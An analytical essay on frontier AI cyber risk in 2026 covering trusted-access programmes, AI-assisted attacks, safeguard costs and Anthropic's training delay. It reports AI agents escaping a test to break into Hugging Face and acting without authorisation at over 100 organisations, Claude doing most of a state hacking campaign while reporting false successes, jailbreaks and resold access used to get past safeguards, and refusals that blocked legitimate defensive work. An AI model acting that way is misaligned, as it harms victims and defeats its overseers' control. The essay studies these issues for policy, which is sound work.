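| Security required | Multi-factor authentication and access keys replaced at least weekly | Stronger authentication, background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing traffic | The same, plus single sign-on and protection against malware |
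| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Applicants for Red Team Access also have to prove that they do this work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A company's own red team must show that it has an established security programme, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that its members have experience.

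In every tier, Anthropic prohibits some uses, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also keeps users' data by default to investigate misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems and its independent bug bounty research and vulnerability reporting. A firm must apply again to use the models for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet allow products that let those clients prompt the model directly.

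Applicants show their identity and that they have a legitimate job. Neither company can verify their intentions, and an honest organisation can still have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account. The completion rates measure how much defensive work the programmes make possible, but not how often approved users abuse their access. More defensive work doesn't guarantee better security. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing's members had found many vulnerabilities but that the programme hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

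#### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, they are the same underlying model, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos, and approval for cyber work doesn't relax the biological safeguards.

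Offering two versions of one model lets Anthropic give the public its best general abilities without giving everyone its best hacking tool. But because both versions have the same underlying hacking ability, a serious jailbreak of Fable could expose much of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos users, and anyone who stole the weights of either would have both versions. OpenAI's Red models differ somewhat because they have extra training that the public models lack, but a jailbroken Astra would still be dangerous.

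### The extension to cryptanalysis

On 8 December, Anthropic began to block the use of Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that make it secure. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* prohibits this research even for vetted users. The ban covers attacks on current encryption standards, on newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and on the design of secure communication protocols. Anthropic attributes the change to the accelerating mathematical abilities of advanced models.

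The new safeguards apply to Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers should still be able to add encryption to an app, find bugs in cryptographic software and replace outdated settings. But Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may block some legitimate work, including designing new cryptography and researching number theory or computational complexity.

Anthropic doesn't explain why vetted users get no exemption. One likely reason is that early access helps defenders less when the attack is on encryption. A company that learns of a bug in its software can often patch it within days, while replacing a widely used encryption method can take years and requires many organisations to act. A new attack on that method could be dangerous for the whole period, even if a well-meaning researcher discovered it.

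Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on Opus. That suggests little disruption for most customers, but the share of blocked work could be far higher among the few who do research in cryptography. The figure also doesn't show how much of the prohibited research the safeguards catch. That may be hard to measure, because trying to break a cipher can look much like ordinary mathematics.

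## Has the harm the category anticipates appeared?

No publicly known cyberattack, with or without AI, has come close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). But by late 2026, AI was helping attackers carry out familiar kinds of attack faster and more cheaply.

### The size of the gap

Read literally, "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. The White House estimated that NotPetya, the costliest attack before AI agents, did about $10 billion of damage. In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, called it the biggest hack in crypto history.

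| Loss | Amount | Share of $200 billion | Number needed to reach $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya (2017) | $10 billion | 5% | 20 |
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion | 3.2% | 32 |
| Binance theft, minus what the FBI seized | $5.1 billion | 2.6% | 39 |
| Binance theft, minus everything frozen | $3.45 billion | 1.7% | 58 |

The third row uses the $1.2 billion seizure reported in SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). The last row uses the $2.85 billion frozen total from Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). That total may include the seizure. Binance hadn't confirmed how much it had recovered, so the net loss could be anywhere between the last row's figure and the full $6.3 billion.

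The Binance hackers moved money from one owner to another, whereas NotPetya destroyed data and stopped work. The economic damage from the theft may therefore be smaller than the sum stolen, although that leaves out whatever North Korea does with the money. Binance announced that it had replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, so the company bore most of the loss.

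The theft exceeds the $1 billion threshold in both OpenAI's legal framework and California's law, but it would count under either only if a model had contributed materially to the loss. Whether AI contributed much is disputed.

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

A developer can see what its own models did during an attack, which outside investigators usually can't. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points. Claude's output also included false successes, such as login details that didn't work. AI clearly mattered in that campaign, but a report like this covers only the attackers a developer catches using its own models.

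By the autumn of 2026, attackers had cheaper options. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) describes "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made software that lets an AI model work through an attack by itself. Developers built these frameworks for authorised security testing, but Martin reports that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted models.

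The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, adjusted immediately when something failed, and cost little to run against many targets. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. But the frameworks were "noisy" and so easy to detect, and good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Martin's account includes no figure for the size of the rise.

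The FBI followed with its own warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order from the Trump administration requires the term (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement agencies, and a broader shift towards "largely automated" attacks. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

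According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the work in these "largely automated" attacks, and the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. The notice is therefore good evidence that such attacks happen, but it can't show how common they are or how much they cost.

ARTEX, the framework that both agencies emphasised, came out as open-source software in July, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the count suggests that removing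 the public copy did little to stop people from using the tool.

### Rising counts with an uncertain cause

Japan has unusually precise figures for breaches, but they don't separate the ones that involved AI. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the numbers that businesses reported to the country's privacy regulator:

| Period | Reported incidents | Average per day |
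|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The figure for April to August is the total of 2,094 incidents reported since April minus those from later months. The daily rate rose fivefold from September to October. The breaches exposed the data of a cumulative 260 million people. That is about twice Japan's population because the total counts many people more than once. The regulator's figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

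The timing fits the British and American warnings, and *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff article, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. Xinhua's report doesn't mention AI. Breaches through outside suppliers, the subject of *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), may also have contributed. If one supplier holds data for many companies, a single break-in can produce many reports, so the count could rise much faster than the number of attacks. AI probably explains some of the increase, but the figures can't show how much.

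American events that autumn show the risk of relying on timing alone. Skinner describes widespread outages that affected Microsoft's platforms and several federal agencies in the weeks before the FBI's warning. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department reported a security incident.

### The dispute over Binance

Binance says the hackers behind the theft first posed as an employer in June. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools before taking the money.

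In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says he thinks the attackers' own use of AI is irrelevant. He argues that the only new element was the AI tool inside Binance, which helped the attackers reach two more engineers' computers on 20 October. He adds that the other steps were old methods and "none of it required a model".

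Others connect the theft to a wider trend. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). That rate doesn't show an increase without a comparable figure from before AI agents. Roberts forecasts that AI will make later thefts like this one worse.

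Even if Segal is right, the hackers might have used AI to write convincing messages or code that they could have written without it. But a theft is evidence for the cyber category only if AI made it possible, larger or cheaper, and nobody has yet published evidence that AI did any of this for these hackers. North Korean groups also still succeed with deception. On the day the FBI announced the Binance seizure, it blamed North Korea for a separate social engineering scheme that had taken $400 million, SecurityWeek reports.

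The internal tool raises a different problem, because an AI assistant with broad access to a company's systems can help an intruder even if it isn't especially good at hacking. The intruder needs its access, and tests of cyber capability don't measure this access. The risk depends on the permissions companies give their tools, and a model far below OpenAI's High threshold could create it. It seems fair to treat the Binance case as a very large theft in which AI was incidental, at least until more evidence appears.

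### Flaws that defenders found and fixed

The figures for defence are larger than those for attacks. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing alone have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, cites Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, on the effects outside the project: large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

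The British government also tested advanced AI systems on its own networks. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and grew into a search of live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. The NCSC plans to extend this kind of search to critical infrastructure and the wider economy through a new £70 million centre.

These figures mostly measure how much work was done, rather than how much safer the software became. Horne credited AI with speeding up the discovery and repair of flaws, but the Linux total doesn't separate the flaws AI found from the rest, or the dangerous ones from the minor ones. "Potential" issues may include false alarms. Nobody knows how many flaws remain. If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and defenders fix 20, an attacker who finds one of the 100 at random still has an 80% chance that it works. The attacker's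 chance falls if both sides use similar models, because they would then tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who had access first would have fixed many of them.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" because AI would uncover, in quick succession, flaws that had been hidden for years. The agency's annual review found that even hackers with links to governments often used flaws that already had a patch. More discoveries may at first increase the danger to organisations that update slowly, since a published patch gives attackers a strong hint about the flaw it fixes.

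### Does attack or defence gain more?

The NCSC has given two answers, which apply to different periods. In September 2026, David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers would gain more than defenders for the time being. Martin's explanation is that an AI agent works best when it can tell whether it has succeeded. An attacker's agent can, because an exploit either works or fails, but defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

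The NCSC was more optimistic about the long run in its annual review, published that November. It expected the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own the systems and can change them, monitor them and decide what normal behaviour looks like. It warned that keeping this advantage would require investment and disciplined adoption. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents.

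Both are expert judgements, and neither rests on a measurement of the balance. One way to measure it would be to compare two lengths of time for each serious flaw:

- defender's time = time to find the flaw + time to write a patch + time to install it everywhere
- attacker's time = time to find the flaw + time to build a working exploit

Defenders win the race for that flaw if their total time is shorter. AI is speeding up almost every step for both sides except installation, which depends on staff, budgets, old equipment and the need to test changes. Suppose a defender once needed 60 days to find a flaw, 10 to patch it and 30 to install the patch, while an attacker needed 60 days to find it and 60 to exploit it. The defender would win by 20 days. If AI made everything except installation ten times faster, the defender would need 37 days and the attacker 12, so the defender would lose by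 25.

These numbers are invented, but they show how equal access to AI can favour attackers when installation is slow. In this example, defenders would need to start at least 25 days before attackers to break even. The NCSC also seems to see slow installation as a bottleneck. On 1 December, after AISI published its Zero Energy results, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the NCSC wanted organisations to patch in hours and put fewer systems on the internet.

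### The High threat model

The attacks of late 2026 fit OpenAI's High threat model well, since they were familiar attacks that automation had made faster and cheaper. The NCSC predicted in 2025 that by 2027, AI tools would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, and that prediction now looks accurate.

The mechanism has appeared, but harm on the scale that OpenAI tracks has not. Ordinary attacks could in principle add up to that scale. If Japan's October rate continued for a year, it would produce about 19,000 reported breaches, which would have to cost an average of $10.6 million each to reach $200 billion. Many breaches cost far less. The necessary average would be much lower if breaches were counted worldwide, so a sustained rise in many countries at once could become very expensive without any single catastrophic attack.

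The evidence also complicates the case for treating this as a risk specific to frontier models. Restrictions on the newest models would not have stopped attackers who used open ones. Illegally resold access is more relevant to developers, because some people are using it to get past account checks on hosted models.

The NCSC's statements also differ, without explanation. On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Both can be true if the rise in attacks was small compared with the surge in discoveries, or if the earlier assessment used older data.

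### The Critical threat model

No published account describes criminals or a government using AI for the kind of new attack that OpenAI's Critical threshold covers. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks it had seen were "new or novel". The 2025 forecast was that the most significant development would be AI that finds flaws and builds exploits for them. Models can now do this, but most of the public evidence comes from defenders and tests. The closest thing to a Critical attack on a real victim is the breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws during a test that went wrong.

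Some attacks of this kind could have gone unnoticed. The frameworks the NCSC described are easy to detect, so they are probably overrepresented in what it sees. A capable government that used a model to find a zero-day would try to leave no trace, and investigators who found the break-in might not be able to tell that AI had discovered the flaw. It is therefore quite possible that espionage has gone undetected, but much less likely that hundreds of billions of dollars in damage has.

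### Why there has been no catastrophe

Safeguards may have helped limit the harm. The models that have done best on cyber tests, such as Astra and Mythos 5, are available to the public only with their most dangerous abilities blocked, and the attackers in the NCSC's account relied largely on weaker models. But the same pattern would appear if attackers chose cheap open models because those were good enough for badly protected targets.

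Limited ability is a good explanation for why open models have not caused a catastrophe, since AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind the frontier. It is a weaker explanation for the most advanced models, whose offensive ability had risen sharply according to the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Even those models have mostly succeeded against networks that nobody was defending. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to break in and also do lasting damage to many organisations before they could respond.

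Attackers may also not want to cause a catastrophe. In its annual review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)). Criminals generally want money, and they gain nothing from wrecking the economy they get it from. This is less reassuring about governments at war or a model acting on its own.

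It is hard to rule out luck as the reason no catastrophic cyberattack has occurred since OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, because so little time has passed. Even if such attacks now happened once every two years on average, there would be an 88% chance of seeing none in the first three months. The decades without one before the release are less reassuring about attackers with tools like Astra than about human attackers without them.

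A better test may come in 2027. If open models stay four to seven months behind, some should match Astra's original abilities between January and April, and their users will be able to remove any safeguards. A sharp rise in damage after that would suggest that restrictions on the best models had been holding attackers back. If little changed, the more likely explanations would be weak motives, better defences or the difficulty of doing damage on that scale. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

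## How is continuing investment in safeguards justified?

For as long as a model is in use, its safeguards take up the AI developer's computing power and time, and keep honest users from getting some of the help they ask for. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). With a fixed number of chips, the company would get through about a sixth less of that work.

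Classifiers that screen customers' requests use computing power too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips. In its example account, classifiers take 4% of the total and serving customers takes 19%, so screening again adds about a fifth to the computing power used to serve customers.

The cost of delays is harder to estimate. Johnson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Anthropic pushed back some launches and limited its own staff's use of one advanced model while it strengthened its monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training that summer and moved resources towards safety.

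Weak safeguards are expensive too. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was spending $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data. If the spending figure is right, a year at that rate would cost about $180 million.

Safeguards can also harm defenders by blocking their legitimate work. For example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its servers.

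### Why an accurate classifier stops so many honest users

Misuse is rare compared with honest security work, so most of the requests a classifier blocks may be honest even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that users send a million cybersecurity requests, 1 in 1,000 of them malicious, and the classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the honest ones. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 19,980 honest ones, or about 21 honest requests for each malicious one.

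The malicious share of blocked requests is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), where p is the malicious share of all requests, s is the share of malicious requests that the classifier blocks, and f is the share of honest requests that it blocks. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Malicious requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Honest share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
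| None | 950 | 19,980 | 95% |
| The classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest requests | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| A slower check reviews every block, upholding 95% of the correct ones and reversing 95% of the mistakes | 903 | 999 | 53% |
| 1 request in 10 is malicious | 95,000 | 18,000 | 16% |

The third row shows why it makes sense for OpenAI to have a slower model review what a fast classifier flags. The last row shows why developers apply stricter rules to suspicious accounts, where misuse is more common. Trusted access lets many honest specialists avoid the strictest screening.

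Blocking 21 honest requests to stop one malicious request could still be worthwhile. If each mistake wastes $50 of someone's time, stopping a malicious request costs honest users about $1,050, and a serious attack does far more damage than that. But many malicious requests would never have led to an attack, and some attackers will get the same help elsewhere. If nine in ten of them switch to another model and do just as well, the cost rises to about $10,500 for each malicious request that doesn't succeed elsewhere. A mistake can also cost much more than $50 if it leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired.

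### Arguments for continuing to spend

OpenAI has promised in its Preparedness Framework to keep adequate safeguards on High and Critical models, so it has a duty to keep funding them. The Safety Advisory Group is meant to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible, but the framework sets no limit on cost.

OpenAI's commitment to safeguards for High models explains why it spends the money, but not whether the money is well spent, because OpenAI wrote the commitment itself and could have written a bad one. The commitment is useful mainly because OpenAI made it before it had a High model to sell. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so Anthropic can't cite a similar commitment for its limits on Mythos and has to defend them by their consequences.

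The framework also gives a reason that doesn't depend on a promise, which is that a developer may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. This is sensible because a catastrophe enters the record of past incidents only after it is too late to prevent it. But that reason alone could justify almost any expense, so the tests and threat models have to show that a particular danger is credible.

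Attackers also adapt. Someone who finds a working jailbreak can share it, so a safeguard left unchanged will probably get weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites "continually adaptive attackers" as a reason the company can't guarantee that its protections against biological misuse will always meet its own recommendations. OpenAI expects to keep improving its safeguards, and promises to review them if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected.

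This is a good argument for maintenance, but it doesn't show that maintenance will succeed. If a developer needs a day to fix a jailbreak and attackers need a month to find the next one, the developer can keep that up indefinitely. If fixes took a month and new jailbreaks took a day, the developer would be paying for a safeguard that hardly ever worked. The refusal scores that OpenAI published for Astra measure the model at release, so they can't show how quickly its protection weakens.

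Better models make misuse more harmful even if attackers don't improve. The expected harm is roughly the number of malicious attempts, times the share that succeed, times the harm each success does. If a new model doubles the harm per success, its developer has to halve the share that succeed to keep the expected harm the same. Anthropic paused general releases in November for this kind of reason. According to Johnson, the company had found that its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models.

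Spending on safeguards need not rise as quickly as the potential harm. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, and thinks most releases may need few new ones. Research into better methods can also remain useful. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research that lowers later risk. In this model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

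Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows. Gan's argument also applies better to developing new safeguards than to running existing ones. A classifier uses computing power every day, and only some of what its developer learns from it will help with the next model.

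Monitoring and isolation also guard against a model that acts without permission. OpenAI introduced its new monitoring in the weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, and in its August statement it cited that incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as the reasons for its concern. If better monitoring had stopped the agents earlier, OpenAI might have avoided much of the investigation that Cross describes.

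The overlap is only partial, because identity checks and blocks on customers' requests don't help against a model that escapes during a test. The models in the July incident were also running without the usual cyber classifiers. So this argument supports monitoring, isolation and alignment training much more than it supports refusing customers.

### The open-weight objection

Restricting a closed model may mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Open-weight models tend to catch up within months, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, so an attacker who can't use the best closed model only has to wait. Many of the attackers in the autumn of 2026 didn't wait, because cheap open models were good enough for their purposes. Meanwhile, the restriction blocks some of defenders' legitimate work. Once an equally capable open model is available, the restriction prevents very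 little misuse but still hinders honest users. It wouldn't help much if most open-weight developers became more careful, because attackers need only one capable release.

The objection is stronger when the lag is shorter. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks has fallen to four to seven months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in general. The security blog's claim that the later GLM 5.3 already matched Mythos 5 would imply a much shorter lag in cyber.

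A lag of even a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an attacker whose model is four to seven months behind the best one can complete tasks only about a third to just over half as long. The newest models have outperformed that trend, so the difference may be larger.

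Supporters of restrictions generally accept that the capability will spread, but they argue that restrictions give defenders with early access time to find and repair flaws. Developers can renew this lead by restricting each new model when it appears. The general public then stays several months behind the vetted users for as long as open models remain that far behind the restricted ones.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they install patches. In an invented example where AI has sped up everything except installation, defenders need 7 days to find and patch a flaw, plus installation time, while attackers need 12 days to find and exploit it. With a four-month head start, defenders finish first if they install the patch within about 125 days. A company with a competent security team can easily do that, but the head start doesn't help a water utility that never installs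 the patch. The example also doesn't account for attackers using a published patch to find the flaw.

Closed developers may also have some control over the lag. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower US progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that American companies have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. AISI's figures show the gap narrowing, but they only cover models released up to June, so they don't show what happened in the autumn.

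*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the think tank Forethought, argues that the lag is the wrong measure of America's advantage over China. It argues that the real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which should increasingly translate into faster progress as AI does more of the research. The US therefore seems able to slow down somewhat without losing its advantage. That may be right about competition between countries, but a criminal with a downloaded model doesn't need to match America's computing power.

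The objection is therefore strong against keeping an ability restricted after open models have caught up, but fairly weak against restricting the newest abilities for a limited time. Developers could reasonably relax a restriction once tests show that a freely available model can do the same work. The objection has little force against monitoring and isolation, because a break-in by OpenAI's own agents harms the victim just as much even if another developer's model could have done it.

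### How the policies treat marginal risk

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' High or Critical models already create whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise and its own safeguards remain more protective. It must share information to support that last claim.

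The requirement to have more protective safeguards than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but almost any safeguards would meet it if the other model is open-weight and has no working ones. The main constraint is then the judgement about overall risk, which gets easier to make as safeguards elsewhere in the industry get weaker. There is no sign that OpenAI has used this provision for cyber, and it gave Astra stricter safeguards than GPT-5.6 Sol.

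Anthropic's policy focuses on how the company makes the decision. A Risk Report must state the residual risk from each listed threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who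 oversees the policy.

Anthropic's version makes it harder for executives to use the argument quietly, but unlike OpenAI's, it doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to assess the threat of cyberattacks, so the company could probably relax a restriction on hacking in response to a competitor's release without going through this process.

### Anthropic's training delay

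On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes the announcement as the sequel to Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei had argued there that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

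Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic paused general releases because its classifiers weren't good enough to prevent misuse. Johnson's article presents the delay and the pause as a single decision, despite their different reasons.

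The open-weight objection does little to weaken the reasons for the training delay. Anyone who stole the weights would have Anthropic's newest abilities immediately, and defenders would lose the time that the lag gives them. Weight security therefore protects whatever benefit the other restrictions have.

The delay does much less to slow AI in general. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay affects one training run, while Anthropic's research continues.

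*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to study a different measure, a waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own AI research. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table compares these proposals with Larsen and Dean's cap on the share of computing power that companies can use to make AI more capable.

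| Measure | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |
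| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | The rapid acceleration of AI progress arrives about a year later | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates suggest that repeated or continuous limits slow progress far more than a single delay does. Their agreement isn't strong evidence, though, because the rows measure different milestones and most of the estimates come from the same group's modelling.

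Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of 2 to 3 days, because the delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a given capability. Employees of several AI companies had described this problem in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

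The delay should be judged by how much security and alignment improved, and whether Anthropic could have made the same improvements without delaying. If six weeks of work makes the model much harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities. Postponing them wasn't its main purpose, so the small estimate isn't a good reason to call the delay a failure.

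Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that deception about a public promise would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The audited accounts of computing power that Larsen and Dean propose would show whether Anthropic changed how it used its chips.

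Critics also think Anthropic's standards are too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects, but calls even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

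They also disagree about how a law should slow companies down. Amodei prefers to block a model's training or release until its safeguards match its abilities, because this rewards companies for building better safeguards. Lifland prefers to limit computing power, and expects unavoidable disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough. Amodei's approach gives companies a stronger commercial reason to keep investing in safeguards, but it depends on someone being able to tell whether the safeguards work.

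### What would show that a safeguard is worth its cost?

A count of blocked requests can't show that safeguards are worth continued investment, because most of those requests may be legitimate. A developer could have experts review a random sample of blocked requests, then publish the share that were malicious and the share of appealing users who were found to be doing authorised work. These figures would replace the invented numbers in the base-rate example.

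It is harder to find out what attackers do after a block. Investigators could compare the tools that known criminal groups used before and after a restriction took effect. The restriction probably helped if the groups' attacks became slower or less ambitious, but it prevented little if they switched to open models and attacked just as successfully. A developer could also introduce a new restriction in some products before others and compare the misuse it detects in each, although it shouldn't leave its most dangerous capabilities unprotected for the experiment.

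The claim that safeguards give defenders time is easier to test. When an open-weight model catches up with an older restricted one, testers could run it on the software versions in use when vetted defenders first got the restricted model. They could then measure what share of the serious flaws it finds had already been fixed, and what share of organisations had installed the fixes. High shares of both would be good evidence that defenders used the time. If most of the flaws were still unpatched on most machines, the restriction would have imposed burdens without achieving its main purpose.

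A developer could measure how quickly a safeguard decays by hiring new testers every month, giving them the same budget and recording how long they take to find a serious jailbreak. A stable or rising time would show that maintenance is keeping up with attackers. To test its monitoring, the developer could plant misbehaving agents in ordinary work without telling the staff on call, then publish how many the system caught and how soon. The 20% overhead would be much easier to defend if the monitors usually stopped those agents before they reached another company's systems.
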